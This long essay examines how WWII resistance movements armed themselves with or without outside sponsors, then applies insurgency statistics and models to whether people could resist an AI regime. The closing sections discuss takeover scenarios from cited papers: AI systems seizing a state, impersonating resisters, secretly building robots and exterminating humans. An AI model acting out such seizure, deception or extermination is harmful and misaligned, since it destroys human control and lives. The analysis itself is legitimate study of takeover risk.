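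Early in 1944 the Japanese learned about the network and began torturing and killing villagers to track it down. Seagrim gave himself up in March, hoping to end the reprisals, and the Japanese executed him in September. His Karen followers had remained loyal for about a year without supplies or any link to India, so their willingness to resist did not depend on SOE. But they could not protect their villages once the Japanese came in force, and no Allied army was close enough to help.

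In 1945 the British Fourteenth Army was driving south and had to reach Rangoon before the monsoon, which it could not do if Japanese reinforcements got to Toungoo first. For Operation Character, Force 136 sent about 110 British officers and NCOs into the Karen hills, along with over 100 men from Burma's peoples. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconquest of Burma 1944–45* reports that they mobilised as many as 12,000 Karens over 7,000 square miles, and that aircraft dropped about 3,000 weapons.

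One weapon was dropped for every four Karens, but not all of them needed to fight in the same way. *Finding Forgotten Allies* (SOE in Burma, 2020) distinguishes mobile levies, who would leave home to attack the Japanese, from home guards, who protected their own villages and kept the Japanese from taking food and shelter there. One Karen officer, Saw Noe, organised elephants and porters, acted as go-between for the British and the village headmen, and kept the pay records for both kinds of recruit.

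The order to attack came on 13 April, according to Asia Media Centre's *The Foe with Fearless Eyes*, and the Karens then ambushed the Japanese retreating down the road. In July, when about 50,000 trapped Japanese tried to break out to the south, the army accepted that SOE's guerrillas killed more of them than its own troops did.

SOE in Burma's *Rewarding Rebuilding Force 136 Recognition of Sacrifice and Heroism* (2021) gives Character's final count as 11,874 Japanese dead, while Colin Mackenzie expected the levies to lose about 400. That is about 30 Japanese dead for each levy lost, and about four for each weapon dropped. The ambushes were scattered over 7,000 square miles, so such an exact total should not be taken literally. The army's admission about July still suggests that the true number was large, since soldiers had no obvious reason to flatter SOE.

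Character depended on SOE for its scale and timing, and the timing worked because the army was advancing down the road. SOE could also change what its teams did. Burma Star Memorial Fund's *Personal Stories* describes a Force 136 team that landed near the road from Maymyo to Mandalay to ambush Japanese traffic and, while settling in, began reporting daily troop movements. The army found the reports so useful that it asked the team to give up the ambushes and keep watching, as SIS would have done. The team kept watching until Mandalay fell.

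### Three years without supplies in Malaya

Before Singapore fell in February 1942, the British trained a small number of Malayan communists to fight behind Japanese lines, then lost contact with them. The communists went into the jungle, armed themselves with weapons that the retreating British had abandoned, and lived on food from Chinese villagers. Their force, the Malayan People's Anti-Japanese Army (MPAJA), was mostly Chinese.

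The worst blow to the movement came from its own leader, Lai Teck, the secretary-general of the Malayan Communist Party. The Japanese had arrested him when they took Singapore, and he became their agent. On 1 September 1942, acting on his information, they raided a secret conference at the Batu Caves, near Kuala Lumpur, and killed most of the more than 100 party and guerrilla leaders there. The MPAJA then avoided battles and built up its strength, and by the spring of 1943 it had about 4,500 fighters.

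British training and abandoned guns helped these guerrillas get started, but they did not need a sponsor to survive. The Germans had crippled SOE's Dutch operation through its radio link, but the MPAJA had no such link for the Japanese to capture. The Japanese controlled the party's leader and still could not destroy the army. Its fighters were spread through the jungle in separate units, close to the villages that fed them, so they could probably carry on for long periods without instructions.

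### An agreement that London did not hear about

In 1943 Force 136 began landing men from submarines on the coast of Perak, in western Malaya, led by John Davis, a former colonial policeman. They met the MPAJA about three months after their first landing in May, according to the Singapore National Library Board (2004), but another of the board's articles (2005) dates the contact to 30 September. The MPAJA's liaison officer was Chin Peng, a young communist who later led the party.

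Around the turn of the year, Davis and Lai Teck wrote an alliance on a page from a school exercise book. Warfare History Network quotes Davis as saying that the communists agreed to follow Allied instructions in fighting the Japanese, and the British agreed to send arms, medicines and instructors. The MPAJA would also help re-establish British control. Davis did not know that Lai Teck was working for the Japanese.

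The agreement had no effect on supplies for over a year. Davis's party missed several meetings with its submarines and lost its wireless sets, so Allied headquarters did not learn what he had agreed until 1 February 1945. In the meantime the guerrillas guarded his first camp, at Segari, and then took him in at Bukit Bidor, where they were strong. For that year the British party depended on the MPAJA for protection and, with hardly any supplies to give, could offer little in return except training and promises.

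Once the radio link was working, Force 136 parachuted in more teams and began dropping arms. The National Library Board estimates that the MPAJA eventually had about 10,000 men in eight battalions, though the movement claimed about 6,500. The MPAJA had therefore reached between 45 and 70 per cent of its final strength by the spring of 1943, before the British sent it anything by air. Some of the later growth must have come before February 1945 too. The airdrops certainly gave the guerrillas better weapons and probably attracted some recruits, but British supplies explain much less of the MPAJA's size than of the Kachin force's.

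The MPAJA could survive for years without the Allies, but its plan for a general attack depended on their landing. In a 1998 interview that appears in Malaysiakini's *CPM betrayed by a double agent*, Chin Peng said the party had expected the Allies to invade from India and Ceylon, and had planned to attack the Japanese from behind when they did. The atomic bombs ended the war first.

### The weapons handed back

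Some in the party wanted to seize power in the weeks between the Japanese surrender and the return of British troops, but the leadership decided against it. Malaysiakini's account treats Lai Teck, who had his own reasons to avoid a revolution, as the crucial factor, so the decision is weak evidence that sending arms gave the British the control they had hoped for. Other guerrillas used their weapons as they pleased. Economic History of Malaya's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, citing the historian Cheah Boon Kheng, reports that reprisals against supposed collaborators helped set off fighting between Malays and Chinese that killed several hundred people by March 1946.

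The British disbanded the MPAJA on 1 December 1945, with parades all over Malaya, and paid each member $350 for surrendering a weapon. A blog post, *Malayan Emergency (1948-1960)*, gives a figure of 5,947 weapons from 6,800 guerrillas, or about seven for every eight people. This figure doesn't show how many British-supplied weapons were returned, because it doesn't separate guns dropped in 1945 from those the guerrillas had picked up in 1942 or taken from the Japanese. A man who had both an old gun and a new one could hand in the old one for the money and bury the new one. The count also leaves out about 3,200 members if the army really had 10,000. After 1948 many of the wartime fighters took up arms against the British.

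## Resistance armed without an outside sponsor

The Malayan guerrillas held out for three years with guns that a defeated British army had left behind. Communists in Yugoslavia and the Philippines built larger armies in much the same way, and the Polish Home Army made submachine guns in occupied Warsaw. These movements are the best evidence that resistance could exist without SOE or OSS. But they were nearly always short of weapons, and they got some of their weapons only because Allied armies were fighting elsewhere.

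### Where the guns came from

Resisters without foreign supplies could collect abandoned weapons, capture, buy or steal them, or make their own. The Home Army did all of these. Stolarski's *Produkcja uzbrojenia i materiałów wybuchowych przez Armię Krajową w latach 1939–1945* lists weapons that Polish soldiers hid in September 1939, weapons taken from the Germans, and purchases from German, Romanian, Italian, Hungarian and Slovak soldiers. The Home Army also bought weapons from professional railway thieves, and Polish workers stole from the German factories that employed them. Allied airdrops began in 1941, but the Home Army was still so short of weapons that it set up its own production.

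Abandoned weapons cost little, but resisters can't order more of them, and they seldom all take the same ammunition. Suppose the forty resisters of the invented market town find forty rifles and 2,000 cartridges. If all the rifles take the same cartridge, each has 50 rounds. But if ten rifles come from each of four armies, and 1,400 of the cartridges fit only the Italian rifles, those ten have 140 rounds each and the other thirty have an average of 20.

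Resistance groups lost people when they captured weapons. If an ambush brings in five rifles and two of the group are killed, arming another forty recruits takes eight ambushes and sixteen lives. Attacks could also lead to the shooting of hostages. In Serbia in the autumn of 1941, German commanders ordered their troops to shoot a hundred hostages for every German soldier killed. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, the Polish Home Army wanted its own sub-machine-gun partly because disarming German patrols usually led to bloody reprisals.

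Buying a pistol from a garrison soldier was safer, if he kept quiet, but it took money. Making weapons required tools, metal, skilled people and a hidden place to work. Cartridges were especially difficult to make, and the Home Army never made them from scratch.

### Yugoslavia before the British came

The Yugoslav army surrendered in April 1941, less than two weeks after the Germans invaded, and many of its rifles never reached the Germans. The communists began their rising in Serbia on 7 July, about two weeks after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Weak German garrisons abandoned several towns, and the Partisans and some Chetniks, who had not yet turned against each other, moved in.

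On 24 September the Partisans took over Užice, in western Serbia, which had an arms factory. They ran it for just over nine weeks and made thousands of rifles, as well as ammunition. No other resistance movement in occupied Europe had anything like it so early. But the Germans began an offensive three days after the Partisans took the town, and had retaken Užice by 1 December. The factory was also a liability to a guerrilla army, because it was worth defending and impossible to carry away. The Partisans lost it and most of their territory in Serbia, but the survivors fought on in the mountains farther west.

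The Partisans had been fighting for 21 months when SOE's first teams reached them. Until then Britain had backed Mihailović.

When Italy surrendered in September 1943, the Yugoslav Partisans gained weapons from a second army, the Italian, as did ELAS in Greece. Allied aircraft brought about 270 tons of supplies to Yugoslavia in the second half of that year. Even if the Partisans had received all of it and had numbered only 100,000, each would have had about five and a half pounds, less than the weight of one sub-machine-gun. The much larger deliveries of 1944 came too late to explain how the Partisans had become a large army.

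### Sub-machine-guns from a wire-netting factory

The Home Army had about 300,000 members, according to Sałaciński's *Selected aspects of undercover production of explosives and explosive devices in 1939-1945* (2018). The Home Army's main production department employed 177 people, and the sabotage branch's workshops employed another 48. A research bureau of about 30 people had a testing ground in the woods near Warsaw. Stolarski's totals for the whole war are below.

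| Product | Number or weight | For every 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the Sten | About 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Błyskawica sub-machine-guns | About 700 | 0.2 |
| Flame-throwers | About 900 | 0.3 |
| Hand grenades | About 400,000 | 133 |
| Cartridges assembled from stolen parts | Over 500,000 | 167 |
| The two main explosives | About 69 tonnes | 23 kg |

The workshops could supply every member with a grenade, but only about one in 180 with a sub-machine-gun. Workers smuggled the cartridge parts out of German factories in Skarżysko-Kamienna and Częstochowa. Some of the finished cartridges were for rifles, but if all of them had fitted the 1,700 homemade sub-machine-guns, each gun would have had 294, almost exactly the number SOE packed with a Sten.

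The Błyskawica ("lightning") was a new design. Wacław Zawrotny and Seweryn Wielanier, two engineers who had never designed a gun, proposed it in September 1942. They wanted a gun as simple as the Sten that would fold to fit under a coat. Forgotten Weapons' *Błyskawica* notes that even owning cutting tools required permission from the German military. The engineers got what they needed through bribery and theft, and paid for much of it themselves. They found it too difficult to make their own barrel and magazine, so they used the Sten's.

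The gun failed to fire at its first test, but it worked by 27 September 1943, the fourth anniversary of Warsaw's surrender to the Germans. At noon that day, one of three men in raincoats took it out in the crowded square in front of the city hall and fired a whole magazine into the air to demonstrate it to the colonel in charge of sabotage.

More than twenty workshops made parts, which five people assembled in the cellars of a church next to a wire-netting factory. A plan of the butt-plate was labelled "electric oven handles". Dividing the work limited what the Germans could learn from a single raid but gave them more places to raid. If each of twenty workshops had a 1 per cent risk of discovery every month, the chance that all twenty would last ten months would be 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so the Home Army had to plan on losing some.

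It ordered 1,300 of the guns and received a little over half. Small Arms Defense Journal estimates that Poles also made at least 2,000 copies and imitations of the Sten. That is twice Stolarski's figure, perhaps because it includes work by other groups. Workshops outside Warsaw made far fewer guns. A partisan band in the Holy Cross Mountains made about 37 to its own design, a craftsman named Grzegorz Choroszman and his sons made 22, and a young blacksmith made about 13.

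The Home Army's arms production was remarkable, but about 63 aircraft carrying SOE's Load A could have delivered as many guns as the 1,700 on Stolarski's list. France was getting nearly that many successful flights every week in early 1944, though matching the Home Army's grenade output at that rate would have taken far longer.

The Home Army's production also failed to keep pace with recruitment. In February 1944 the Kraków district had over 40,000 grenades for about 17,400 soldiers, or 2.3 each. By the middle of the year it had almost the same number for 90,000 soldiers, or fewer than one for every two. Sałaciński's figure of 17,400 may cover only officers, non-commissioned officers and cadets, in which case the fall was less steep. Either way, the Home Army gained men faster than weapons, as the maquis did that summer.

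Polish arms production still depended partly on London. The Sten was a British design, and once the Home Army had a few to study, it could make a thousand copies. Production also cost money, and London sent the Poles plenty of it. Cash is much lighter than guns, so a sponsor with few aircraft could do more for a movement with workshops than for one without them.

### The Warsaw Ghetto

The Jews of the Warsaw Ghetto had worse access to weapons than almost anyone else in occupied Europe. They lived behind a wall, and the Germans had already deported most of the ghetto's people to be murdered. The Jewish Combat Organisation had about 600 fighters and the Jewish Military Union about 400. Their closest equivalent to an outside sponsor was the Home Army, which operated in the same city and was short of arms itself.

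According to one list, the Home Army gave the Military Union 2 heavy and 4 light machine-guns, 21 sub-machine-guns, 30 rifles, 50 pistols and over 400 grenades. That is 107 firearms for 400 people. The Combat Organisation was less well equipped, with mostly pistols and homemade grenades and petrol bombs. Yitzhak Suknik helped organise the production of these grenades and bombs.

The fighters first fired on the Germans in January 1943. When the Germans came to empty the ghetto on 19 April, they met resistance that lasted about four weeks. The Germans used an average of 2,090 men a day and reported 16 of their own dead, while the resistance estimated German casualties at 300. By their own count, the Germans killed or captured 56,065 Jews, about 36,000 of whom they sent to extermination camps. Suknik died on 8 May while trying to escape through the sewers.

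The ghetto fighters did not need a sponsor to resist, since they were going to die whether they fought or not. More guns from outside could have prolonged the fighting and might have helped some people escape. The extra guns could hardly have saved the ghetto, because its people had nowhere to retreat and no army was near enough to relieve them.

### The Huks in the Philippines

On 29 March 1942, as American and Filipino troops were losing the battle for Bataan, communists, socialists and peasant leaders met in a forest clearing in central Luzon and formed the Hukbalahap, or People's Army against the Japanese. Many of its recruits were tenant farmers who gave at least half their crop to a landlord. *The Hukbalahap Insurrection* (Greenberg 1986), a US Army history, reports that the Huks began with 500 men and fewer than 500 weapons.

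The Huks' commander, Luis Taruc, sent people to search the battlefields for weapons after Bataan fell in April 1942 and Corregidor in May. Fleeing soldiers traded their guns for civilian clothes. The Huks also ambushed patrols, confiscated privately owned weapons and stole from caches that American-led guerrillas had hidden. By the end of the year they had 2,000 small arms and a few machine-guns. In March 1943 Taruc claimed 10,000 active supporters, of whom about a third had weapons. The share of the French maquis with weapons was no higher in June 1944, after three years of supply flights from England.

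The Huks asked for American help. In May 1942 their delegates spent three weeks in the Candaba Swamp talking to officers from the American-led guerrillas. They offered to accept American military direction if they kept control of their own politics and recruiting. Two of the officers carried the draft agreement to their commander, Colonel Thorpe. The other two stayed behind as a sign of good faith, but escaped because they were sure he would refuse. Other accounts say the two sides agreed to share equipment, but Greenberg describes the Huks as fighting on without American support.

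The Japanese tried repeatedly to destroy the Huks. In September 1942 an offensive around Mount Arayat killed or captured few of them but threw their organisation into confusion. In March 1943 about 5,000 Japanese soldiers, police and Filipino auxiliaries surrounded some fifteen Huk squadrons, each nominally 100 strong. The attackers left after ten days with nearly a hundred prisoners, but most of the Huks had slipped through the lines. The Japanese also tortured and killed villagers, which brought Taruc more recruits.

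Greenberg puts the Huks at 15,000 armed fighters by the end of the war, while another count has 9,000 in 1944. Both figures may be right, since American troops invaded Luzon in January 1945 and the retreating Japanese would have left weapons behind. By either count, the Huks' armed force grew at least eighteenfold in three years without a sponsor.

The Huks could also ignore what the Americans wanted. In 1944 their attacks on the Japanese declined because the party's leaders preferred to consolidate their hold on central Luzon, and the Huks fought American-led guerrillas for territory. General MacArthur, the American commander, then ordered the Huks disarmed, and the authorities offered official recognition and veterans' benefits to only two Huk squadrons.

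### Danish petrol, dynamite and copied Stens

Danish resisters had no large battlefield to search for weapons, because their army had fought for only a few hours in April 1940. The Germans left the Danish government in office until August 1943, and resistance started slowly. The first communist sabotage cells, led mainly by veterans of the Spanish Civil War, had so few arms that they often used petrol and matches. Saboteurs later stole explosives and made copies of the Sten gun in small workshops, though only in the hundreds.

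Danish sabotage started without SOE's help but came to depend on it for some of its scale. Holger Danske, one of the largest sabotage groups, was founded in April 1943 and eventually had about 350 volunteers. In its first year it blew up the Forum, a large exhibition hall in Copenhagen. One of its founders, Jens Lillelund, developed contacts with the British to get weapons and explosives. With British supplies, Danish saboteurs could attack more targets that would not burn, such as railways.

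### What the self-armed movements had in common

| Movement | Size | How long it lasted before much outside supply | Effect of later supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslav Partisans | Probably over 100,000 by late 1943 | More than two years | Helped a large army hold ground |
| Polish Home Army | About 300,000 | Never well supplied | Remained short of arms |
| Warsaw Ghetto fighters | About 1,000 | About four weeks of fighting | None came |
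| Huks | 9,000 to 15,000 armed | Nearly three years | None came |
| Danish saboteurs | About 350 in Holger Danske | A year or so | More explosives and guns |

The largest of these movements began with the weapons of a defeated army. The Huks and the Partisans also had swamps, forests or mountains to hide in. Such cover was less useful to people making weapons, who needed a city's machine shops and traffic noise. This may be why one network in Warsaw made about ten times as many sub-machine-guns as the three rural workshops combined.

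A strong organisation seems to have mattered everywhere. The Huks set up village councils that found recruits, food and information for the fighters. They also used force, and sometimes threatened an experienced soldier's family to make him join. The Home Army, though not a party, had pre-war officers and let its designers claim back their expenses once their gun passed its trials.

These cases make self-reliance look more successful than it was, because they are the movements people remember. Groups that started with a few shotguns and lost them in their first ambush left little trace, and nobody knows how many there were.

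### Did the larger war arm them?

A defender of the dependence claim could reply that all of these movements still benefited from the Allies. The Huks fought with guns that the United States had shipped to the Philippines. The Italians surrendered because the Allies had invaded Italy. Germany and Japan were fighting elsewhere and could spare few troops for Užice or Mount Arayat.

The reply is weakest on the abandoned guns. Taruc got the rifles from Bataan without anyone in Washington deciding to give them to him, and nobody could make him obey by threatening to send no more. Occupations also usually begin with an army's defeat, so resistance movements can often find abandoned weapons. The Italian weapons are different because the Partisans would not have had them in 1943 without the Allied armies. But those armies were not sponsors, and Italy would still have surrendered if SOE had closed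 in 1942.

The point about troops is much stronger. When the Germans concentrated troops against Užice, they took it in two months. The Japanese surrounded the Huks for ten days and then left, but might have starved them out if they had been able to stay for a year. In the ghetto the Germans had all the troops they needed. The Partisans, the Home Army and the Danes all ended the war with Allied armies nearby or in their country, so their cases don't show how they would have fared against an occupier with no other enemy.

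The Partisans and the Huks therefore show that resistance could exist and grow without a sponsor. The Danes and the ghetto fighters show only that it could exist without one. The Home Army was partly independent, since it made many of its own weapons but received money from London. Most of these cases do not show that resistance could exist or grow without a larger war.

The Huks come closest to passing that test too, because they fought again after the war. From 1946 they rebelled against the newly independent Philippine government, which had no world war to distract it. Greenberg describes no foreign supplier. By 1950 the government was close to collapse, but it was also corrupt, badly led and a much weaker opponent than the Japanese army. Greenberg credits its recovery to Ramon Magsaysay, who became defence secretary that year and reformed the army, and to American money, equipment and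 advice, without which he thinks the government would have lost. When Taruc surrendered in May 1954, fewer than 2,000 Huks were still fighting.

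## Could people resist an AI regime without an outside sponsor?

The Philippine government that the Huks nearly brought down relied on human soldiers and officials. In an AI regime, AI systems would make the main decisions and machines would do much of the enforcing. Such a regime might have no foreign enemies, and its soldiers would not sell anyone their rifles. The wartime record suggests an argument that nobody could raise a large armed force against it:

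1. Armed resistance grows large only with an outside sponsor, or when a rival power is at war with the occupier.
2. An AI regime with worldwide reach would leave neither.
3. Nothing inside its territory could replace them.
4. Therefore no large armed resistance could form.

The conclusion follows if all three claims are true. Historians can test only the claim about sponsors and rival powers, because nobody has yet lived under an AI regime. The other two are inferences about what such a regime could do.

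### Sponsors and success since 1945

*How Insurgencies End* (2010), from the American research organisation RAND, compares 89 modern insurgencies. Jones (2008) looked at 90 in *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations* and found a similar pattern.

| Insurgents' outside support | Result in RAND's 89 cases | Share won in Jones's 90 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Won more than half | Over 50% |
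| Only emigrants or other non-state groups | Won about as often as they lost | Just over 30% |
| None | Won 3 of 18 | 17% |
| A foreign state that later withdrew completely | 1 win for every 4 losses | – |

The two studies probably count many of the same wars, since RAND published both and their figures match (three out of 18 is 17 per cent). The number of unsupported groups is also small, and the 2010 study gives inconsistent figures for them. It also reports three wins and 18 losses in one place, and only one success in another. Even if three out of 18 is right and those wars were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 41 per cent.

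Sponsors may also choose groups that would have done well without their help. In *Quantifying the Global Support Network for Non-State Armed Groups (NAGs)*, Cai, San-Akca and colleagues (2021) mapped which states supported which armed groups between 1945 and 2010. Groups with more state backers lasted longer. But groups that last longer also have more time to find backers, and Cai and colleagues suggest that success attracts support.

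The figure for withdrawn support is harder to explain this way, because those groups had already attracted a sponsor. Greek communists who rebelled after the war got weapons, training and refuge from Yugoslavia. In July 1949 Tito, whom SOE had once supplied, closed the border because the rebels had sided with Moscow against him. The rebels lost the war by the end of the year, but by then they had also begun fighting conventional battles against a much-improved army ten times their size. RAND warns that its findings are correlations, and in Greece the closed border may have hastened a defeat that was already coming.

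These figures show how often groups won, but the argument depends on whether they could grow. Every unsupported group in the figures had formed and fought long enough to be counted. Small Wars Journal describes two that lost to the British, the communists in Malaya after 1948 and the Mau Mau in Kenya. The Malayan communists got only nominal moral support from China, and there is no evidence that the Mau Mau got any foreign help, yet both fought for years. RAND thinks that without Chinese and Soviet aid the North Vietnamese could at best have kept up an insurgency, perhaps a low-level one. In that case, the sponsors affected the scale and outcome of the war more than whether it happened.

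The FARC, a guerrilla movement in Colombia, grew large without needing a sponsor because it funded itself through drug trafficking. It took over a large zone inside the country and had about 17,000 members in 2001. But much of its drug money ultimately came from users in the United States, so it still depended on foreign buyers. A worldwide regime might be able to close that market.

The first claim is therefore too strong. The evidence that unsupported insurgents rarely win is fairly good, but it does not show that they can never become numerous. The Huks' rebellion after 1946 and the FARC are clearer counterexamples than the self-armed movements of the war, whose occupiers were also fighting a rival power.

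### What governments cut off

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) examined 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its statistics cover 59 of them, excluding one with an unclear result and others judged to have been decided by the end of colonialism or apartheid. Every government that won had substantially reduced the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence or refuge. Only two governments did this and lost. Governments won 12 of the 14 cases in which they reduced these supplies but the insurgents stayed popular.

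This supports the argument that supplies matter more than sympathy, but resistance movements can get supplies from local people as well as from abroad. The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* explains that governments have usually reduced these supplies by persuading local people to stop helping, by controlling borders or by diplomacy. A worldwide regime would have no borders to control and no foreign governments to negotiate with, so it could concentrate on local people.

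Repression might still drive people to resist. In *Paths to Victory*, 33 governments combined escalating repression with collective punishment, and 23 of them lost. Only eight of the other 26 governments lost. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) shows mathematically how a government can lose by using more firepower, because harm to civilians brings the insurgents recruits. The paper adds that extreme brutality can have the opposite effect by cutting insurgents off from the population. An AI regime that could identify individual resisters would have less reason to punish whole villages, and so might avoid a mistake that has lost human governments many wars.

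The 12 omitted cases also matter because a colonial power could go home when the war became too expensive or too unpopular with its voters, while an AI regime might have no voters and nowhere else to go.

### A mathematical model of revolt

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) offers another way to think about foreign help. Its model divides a country into districts that support the rebels and districts that support the regime. Either side can hold either kind of district, but each fights better where people support it. S is the share of the population that supports the rebels, and four numbers describe how effectively each side captures territory. The values below are invented.

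| Symbol | Who is attacking, and where | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_S | Rebels, in districts that support them | 0.3 |
| h_S | Regime, in districts that support the rebels | 0.5 |
| f_C | Regime, in districts that support it | 0.8 |
| h_C | Rebels, in districts that support the regime | 0.1 |

Without foreign help, the regime wins if f_S/h_S is less than (1 − S)/S, where S is the share of the population that supports the rebels. f_S/h_S is 0.6, so the rebels lose with 60 per cent support, despite their majority, because (1 − S)/S is then 0.67. With 62.5 per cent support they could hold out for a stalemate. To win, they need S/(1 − S) to be greater than f_C/h_C, which is 8, so they need the support of more than 89 per cent of the population.

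Now suppose a foreign air force joins in on the rebels' side, and the regime can't shoot down enough aircraft to matter. Let λ_C be the air force's strength in districts that support the regime. The rebels win if

λ_C > f_C(1 − S) − h_C × S.

With 60 per cent support, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.26. An air force about a third as effective as the regime's troops in those districts would be enough. Aircraft that attacked only in districts already supporting the rebels would prevent a defeat but could not bring victory.

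SOE and OSS mostly gave indirect help, such as weapons, training and intelligence, which in the model multiplies the rebels' own effectiveness. In the example, the rebels need to fight only 11 per cent better in friendly districts to avoid defeat, but more than five times better in hostile ones to win. This would help explain why a sponsor could keep the maquis going but it took armies to liberate France.

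The result does not depend on how many fighters each side starts with, because a small force hidden among the population is hard to find. But the model assumes that the rebels already hold some friendly territory. If they hold none, nobody in the model ever challenges the regime, so it cannot show whether a resistance could form.

The model also assumes that both sides depend on the population for soldiers, information and most other resources, so a regime that nobody supported would have no base from which to fight. An AI regime with enough machines could still send out patrols without any supporters, so the 89 per cent in the example would not guarantee victory.

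Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test the model. In 2011 they predicted that President Assad of Syria would lose an armed revolt. He fell in December 2024, but only after 13 years of war with foreign powers on both sides, a case the model does not cover.

### If the takeover stopped at a border

An AI system might take over one country and leave the rest free. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with Chile's military coup of September 1973. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent, but he could do little to stop the armed forces turning against him. An AI system could conceivably organise a similar takeover through remote coordination, with few warning signs and little time to prepare.

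After a coup of this kind, neighbouring countries would still have armies, airfields and radio stations, and they would have a strong reason to arm people inside the captured state, since the AI system might attack them next. They could therefore act as sponsors, although they might not dare to if the regime had nuclear weapons.

Even a worldwide takeover might not happen all at once. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of people but fewer than half accept them, and a major war breaks out between those who accept and those who refuse. The people who refuse would presumably have many of the world's weapons, so they would be a large armed resistance from the first day. In this scenario they lose, and the survivors live comfortably under AI control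 for a while.

A free state that armed people under an AI regime would have considerable leverage over them, because they would have few other sources of supplies. It might also be a poor sponsor. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, received money or military aid from at least a dozen governments, but RAND finds that none of them gave enough to bring it victory. China trained a few of its fighters and supplied a few weapons, then moved on to other groups. RAND adds that not every sponsor has the insurgents' interests at heart.

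A rival AI system could be a more capable sponsor than any of these governments, but the resisters would know even less about its aims. If the rival and the regime reached an agreement, the supplies could stop suddenly. The resisters would also have to make sure that the offer of arms had not come from the regime.

### Weapons, money and messages under the regime

Some insurgents have found nearly all the weapons they needed in their own country. In Iraq's Anbar province after 2003, old bunkers and hidden dumps held an almost limitless supply of weapons. Many of the insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training, and they could make bombs in a garage. RAND thinks they relied more on safe areas inside the province than on refuge in Syria. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the strongest of the groups, lost its hold on Anbar in 2007, when American troops and local militias took those safe areas.

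People under an AI regime might find plenty of guns too, though rifles might not be much use against its machines. They would also need somewhere to hide. RAND considers a refuge inside the country perhaps as valuable as one a foreign government offers willingly, but a desert or a forest would be much less use against a regime that could watch all of it from the air at once.

The way the regime came to power would affect how many abandoned weapons resisters could find. A defeated army leaves rifles on the battlefield. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a slower process, in which commanders replace people with AI systems because the systems are faster and perhaps cheaper, until nobody can properly oversee them. The armed forces would then hand over their working weapons themselves, leaving none on a battlefield for resisters to collect.

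Money might be easier for the regime to control than guns. If people paid for everything electronically, the regime could see each payment and freeze any account. Resisters could use cash, gold or barter instead, though the regime could abolish cash and notice unusual trades. The Dutch government in exile in London guaranteed loans to the Dutch underground bank. If no outside government were left to do this, lenders would have to trust that the resisters would win and repay them.

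Two people who had exchanged one-time pads by hand could still keep the contents of their messages secret. The AI regime's superior intelligence would not help it break a cipher like that of SOE's silk pads, provided that the users kept the pads secret and never used any part twice. But the regime might notice that the two were in contact, or watch one of them encipher a message.

An AI regime could also pose as a resister. In the Netherlands, a small German staff ran about 11 false radio links. An AI system might hold thousands of false conversations at once, each in a voice the listener knew. Someone could join what seemed to be a group of forty people and be its only real member. Meeting in person would prevent this, though it would not keep out human informers.

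An invented example shows how much the risk of exposure matters. Suppose 250 people each try to build a group the size of the one in the market town. Each has to recruit 39 others, one at a time, and approaching the wrong person even once destroys the whole group.

| Risk of exposure at each approach | Chance that a group reaches forty | Groups that succeed | People in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98^39, or 45% | About 114 | About 4,500 |
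| 5% | 0.95^39, or 14% | About 34 | About 1,350 |
| 10% | 0.90^39, or 1.6% | About 4 | About 160 |

A regime could keep the resistance tiny without watching everyone perfectly. In this example, raising the risk from 2 to 10 per cent would be enough, and a regime might do that by using telephones to listen to conversations. The example assumes that people keep recruiting in the same way as the danger grows. In practice they would probably form smaller groups, which would last longer but find it harder to act together.

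*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would know exactly what to say to make people do what it wanted. They also generally hold that if anyone activated such a system before learning how to give it safe goals, people could never regain control. If they are right, weapons and ciphers would hardly matter, because the regime could talk people out of resisting.

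AI systems in 2026 can already be very persuasive, and they can break into computer networks with little human direction. These abilities make large-scale impersonation and surveillance easy to believe, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI system could persuade anyone of anything, especially someone without a phone. The claim that nothing inside the territory could replace a sponsor is therefore plausible for money and doubtful for secret messages. For weapons, its plausibility depends on the kind of takeover.

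### A regime that still needed people

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) expects resistance to a superintelligent AI to be useless, because the AI could probably exterminate people fairly easily. But a regime that needed human workers could not kill them all without hurting itself. The paper also suggests that slavery would be a poor way to make people work, and that manipulation or mood-altering pills might work better.

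Workers would have some of what resisters otherwise get from a sponsor. A technician who repairs the regime's machines has tools and knows where the machines break. Polish workers were able to steal cartridge parts from German factories because the Germans had to let them in. Workers could also do damage without weapons, by working slowly or badly.

Soldiers and officials are workers too, and a regime that relied on them would risk disobedience. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI systems could allow disobedience of that kind. It also suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep people in control of their forces. Such a rule would also help resisters, since a human officer can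 change sides. RAND notes that officers' defections marked the turning point of the Cuban revolution in 1958.

The workers' power would last only until the regime could replace them. In the scenario with two AI systems, the victors secretly build enough robots to run the economy without humans. The remaining people do not notice because they are no longer allowed to look into security matters, and the systems then exterminate them. It is hard to see how an armed movement could grow, let alone win, against a worldwide regime with this capacity. That judgement is based on the machines' assumed abilities, and RAND's statistics about human wars add little to it.

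A long conflict would probably favour the regime. The median insurgency in RAND's study lasted ten years, and governments' chances improved slightly as wars went on. If an AI regime needed human technicians for only another five years, a resistance movement in a ten-year conflict would lose the power that this need gave it halfway through.
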